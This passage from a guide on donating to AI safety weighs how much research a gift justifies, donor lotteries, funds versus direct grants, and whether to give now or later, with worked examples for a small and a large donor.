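Research is worth doing if it improves the gift by more than the donor's time is worth. Let d be the gift, g the fraction by which research raises its expected value, h the hours spent and w the value of an hour. Research pays if

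g·d > h·w

The value of an hour, w, is the value of what the donor would otherwise have done with it, such as earning more money to give away. If the donor would have watched television, w may be close to zero in charitable terms.

The table uses the 10 and 50 hours that Lightcone Commons recommends to its funders, and the three hours it suggests for those who bring an evaluator they already trust. The assumed value of an hour is $50 for the smaller donor and $200 for the larger.

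| Hours | Cost to the $5,000 donor | Improvement needed | Cost to the $250,000 donor | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $150 | 3% | $600 | 0.24% |
| 10 | $500 | 10% | $2,000 | 0.8% |
| 50 | $2,500 | 50% | $10,000 | 4% |

Suppose ten hours of reading has a 10 per cent chance of leading a donor to a charity twice as good as the original choice, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected improvement is 10 per cent, so the smaller donor breaks even, while the larger one gains $25,000 of value for $2,000 worth of time. Mowshowitz similarly advises donors to match their research to the size of the gift, and to do less if the effort might stop them giving at all.

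In a donor lottery, small donors pool their money and only the winner has to research where to give it. If 50 people each put in $5,000, each has a 2 per cent chance of directing the whole $250,000. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* explains that each donor still directs $5,000 on average. If the winner spends 50 hours on research at $50 an hour, the cost is $2,500, or 1 per cent of the pot. The research therefore needs to improve the choice by only 1 per cent to cover its cost, compared with 50 per cent for someone giving $5,000 alone.

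Lotteries are hard to find now. *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports that Giving What We Can ran 16, worth $4.7 million in total, and held the last in January 2025. Giving What We Can had preliminary talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about taking them over, but EA Funds' announcement of its new fund does not mention a lottery. Lotteries can also be slow, since some past winners still had money to allocate when Giving What We Can stopped running them. Friends could organise their own, but they would need to trust the winner and check gambling and tax law.

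Small donors can also apply the same research to more money. Someone who spends ten hours choosing a charity and then gives it $5,000 a year for three years needs the research to make those gifts only 3.3 per cent more effective to justify the time. Publishing the reasons for a gift can also attract other people's money. Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research began with an $8,000 grant from a regrantor, Neel Nanda. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund's founder mentioned it in a forum post, which led Coefficient to pay for the rest. Few gifts will have that effect, and Manifund has an interest in publicising the ones that do.

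### When direct giving wins

EA Funds argues that most individuals will do better by giving through a fund, because a fund sees thousands of applications and can follow up on the results. People giving alone tend to notice organisations with communications staff, which often have the least need for more money. EA Funds was raising money when it wrote this, but it concedes that some well-connected donors can find better projects than a fund would recommend.

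Mowshowitz is keener on direct giving, but his reasoning supports the same distinction. If a project is excellent and easy to understand, someone has probably funded it already, so the easily understood projects that still need money are disproportionately ones that other funders turned down. A donor who knows an excellent researcher no funder has heard of can avoid this problem.

Such knowledge is valuable partly because there are so few professional grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that the field has at most 60, which means an average of at least $31 million in grants each in 2026. A friend who has spent five hours on a $20,000 proposal may well know more about it than any grantmaker does.

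An example from Manifund suggests that early donors can achieve a lot, but it is unreliable. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats these gifts as if they had bought shares. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. On that basis, the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of Manifund's entire regranting programme to date.

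The calculation measures how much money Timaeus attracted, not how much it reduced the risk from AI. The result also depends heavily on the credited share. At 5 per cent, the gain would be 13-fold. Manifund chose the example after learning how it turned out, and other donors might have supported Timaeus anyway. But the example shows that a small group can become part of a very large one within three years.

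Donors who have found an unusual project themselves should probably fund it directly instead of joining a lottery or a fund. *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* recommends lotteries but makes this exception, because individual donors are a source of experiments and different opinions. A group may also need named or independent supporters. To a grantee, the 2,171 people behind Longview's fund look like one funder, which does little to help an organisation that needs to show broad support.

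Diversification is a weaker reason to choose a fund. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, Lewars notes that only about 4 per cent of venture capital investments return more than ten times the money. If grants behaved the same way, a donor making five grants would have an 82 per cent chance of missing every big success, compared with 2 per cent for a fund making 100. But a donor who supplies a twentieth of the fund's money can take credit for only a twentieth of its successes, so if the grants are equally good, the expected value per dollar is the same either way. Diversification matters more to donors who would stop giving after several failures, as Lewars thinks most would.

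### Giving now or later

Suppose the donor earns a return R by investing the money for a year, and the good done by each dollar falls by a fraction F over that year. Waiting does more good only if

(1 + R)(1 − F) > 1

For small changes, this means the return must exceed the fall. With a return of 7 per cent and a fall of 30 per cent, $1,000 grows to $1,070 but does only as much good as $749 given today. The return would have to be about 43 per cent to make up for that fall.

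| Yearly fall in what a dollar achieves | Value of $1,000 after one year at 7% | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,070 | $1,225 |
| 5% | $1,017 | $1,050 |
| 15% | $910 | $752 |
| 30% | $749 | $420 |

The 30 per cent figure is an assumption, but a rough calculation gives a similar result. Suppose the next dollar does half as much good whenever a field's funding doubles. If Anthropic's staff added the $660 million a year estimated earlier to the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, the value of the next dollar would fall by 26 per cent. The fall would be smaller if new organisations appeared that could use the money well, and larger if Anthropic's founders or the OpenAI Foundation also gave heavily.

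*End of year donation taxes 101* explains that Americans who need more time to choose charities can set the amount they donate for the current tax year by putting the money in a donor-advised fund. But they have to decide in advance how much should go to deductible charities and how much to other groups, such as those that lobby.

### Kaufman's argument for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, a former Google engineer, argued for giving sooner in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025). He imagined having $200,000 to give to his favourite charity, which would receive $1 million from other donors that year and $10 million the next. He could give it all immediately or half each year. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9 per cent if he gave it immediately, but by only 1 per cent if he waited a year. Because programmes take time to grow, he expected early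 money to be especially useful if it prepared an organisation to spend more later.

If doubling a charity's funding halves the value of the next dollar, giving that $100,000 early makes it nearly nine times as valuable. A small group's income could plausibly rise tenfold, as in Kaufman's example. The whole field's probably won't, since the $660 million from Anthropic's staff would increase the field's funding by only about 36 per cent. The argument for giving early is therefore strongest for small organisations that the new donors are likely to support, and weak for groups they will probably avoid, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development.

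Kaufman recognised that Anthropic could fail or take a long time to list, and that its staff might fund other causes. At the time, the median listing date on a prediction market was June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months before that date, at about five times the $300 billion valuation in his article. It is still uncertain whether its staff will fund other causes.

His advice looks good so far, though Anthropic's donors are not the main reason. The known funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and Coefficient supplies nearly half of the increase. By the same rule of thumb, the value of an additional dollar fell by about 69 per cent in a year. The real fall is probably smaller, because some of the 2026 grants cover several years and new organisations have appeared. But someone who gave in December 2025 still gave before a large increase in funding.

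In *Donating 80% while it still counts*, a follow-up from May 2026, Kaufman reports that he and his wife drew on their savings to give away 81 per cent of their income in 2025, up from their usual half. His main reason by then was that the next few years could decide whether very powerful AI turns out to be disastrous. He thought their savings would improve their own lives only if the future were fairly normal, which seemed increasingly unlikely to him.

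They would be financially secure even if they were wrong. After paying off their house, they would still have about $1 million, and they rent out parts of the house for $4,800 a month. He calculated this would give them around $100,000 a year before tax. One reader with much smaller retirement savings found the post slightly alarming. That reader has good reason to keep more, since an ordinary retirement is still possible and someone who runs out of money can't keep giving.

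Organisations also need time to prepare for larger gifts. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of courses and fellowships but too few organisations to employ the people who complete them. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens, and large funders can later expand only groups that already exist. EA Funds also cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field grows enough in time. Both points favour giving early to new organisations more than to established ones.

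Large funders can use the same reasoning, which leaves small donors less to gain by giving early. In global health, Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected future giving to increase. If it spent its AI safety money earlier, until a dollar did equal good in each year, small donors would gain nothing by giving early. Coefficient probably can't do that for small new groups, because its staff lack the time to evaluate them.

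### Keeping a reserve

Lewars worries about the opposite risk, that AI shares will crash and the field will lose much of its funding. A dollar could then do more good than at any other time, but only donors who had moved their money into other investments would still have money to give. Semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost over $1 trillion in July 2026. He also cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, in which most returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt.

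His argument is a strong reason to diversify but a weaker reason to delay giving. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a crash within a year, and that without a crash the good a dollar does falls by 30 per cent. A reserve held outside AI shares and earning 7 per cent would then do more good than giving now only if a dollar did almost 1.9 times as much good after a crash as it does today. If the chance of a crash is 10 per cent, a dollar would have to do about three times as much good.

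An 80 per cent fall in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would leave the field with about $1.7 billion a year, on the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's staff. That is slightly less than the field expects to receive in 2026, so by the rule of thumb a dollar would do about 9 per cent more good than it does today. A particular group might need emergency funding much more urgently. Most donors, though, would find it simpler to give now and let the charity keep part of the gift as a reserve.

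A promise to renew a grant is a better reason to hold money back. Lewars suggests that donors work out how much they can safely commit over two years, so that they can keep supporting a project that goes well. A reliable promise of money for next year lets a charity hire someone this year, so the reserved money helps before the charity receives it. The promise is much less reliable if the donor keeps that money in shares of a single AI company.

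### Two donors in December 2026

Ruth is a hospital statistician who gives $5,000 a year and values her time at $50 an hour. She knows nobody in AI safety, so she spends two hours, worth $100 or 2 per cent of her gift, comparing the Transformative AI Fund with Longview's public fund. She would like to see the Transformative AI Fund's first report before deciding. If her money earns 7 per cent a year and the good each dollar does falls by 30 per cent a year, waiting a month costs about $120, which is reasonable if the report could change her mind. If the report hasn't appeared by then, she gives to Longview's fund, which has published an account of its grants.

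Her choice changes if a former colleague asks for $5,000 to check the statistics in published tests of AI models. Ruth knows his work and can judge the plan herself. She spends five hours on it, at a cost of $250, and asks whether he has applied anywhere else. If she thinks his project would do at least 10 per cent more good than the fund, she should pay for it directly. The project is too small to interest Coefficient, so her money is unlikely to displace a larger grant.

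Daniel has $250,000 to give, all in shares of a company that makes AI chips. He first transfers the shares to a donor-advised fund that will sell them at once, because another month like July could cost him far more than any mistake in choosing charities. He then spends three hours with Coefficient's advisers, asking which groups Good Ventures can't support and which are about to receive large grants, but he doesn't leave the whole decision to them.

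He puts $100,000 into the next round of Lightcone Commons and pays a $5,000 fee. He spends ten hours choosing two evaluators, one of whom often disagrees with Coefficient. The platform expects to make its recommendations in late January, and funders must pay within two months. The money should therefore arrive before most Anthropic staff can sell their shares in May. He gives another $50,000 to a regrantor, a researcher he has known for years who can fund small projects within days.

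That leaves $95,000. Daniel spends ten hours investigating a policy group that Coefficient's advisers mentioned, gives it $45,000, and keeps $50,000 in short-term government bonds for the following year. His 23 hours are worth $4,600, which together with the platform's fee is just under 4 per cent of his money. He promises the group in writing that he will make the second payment if it has met its targets, so the group can advertise for a researcher in January.
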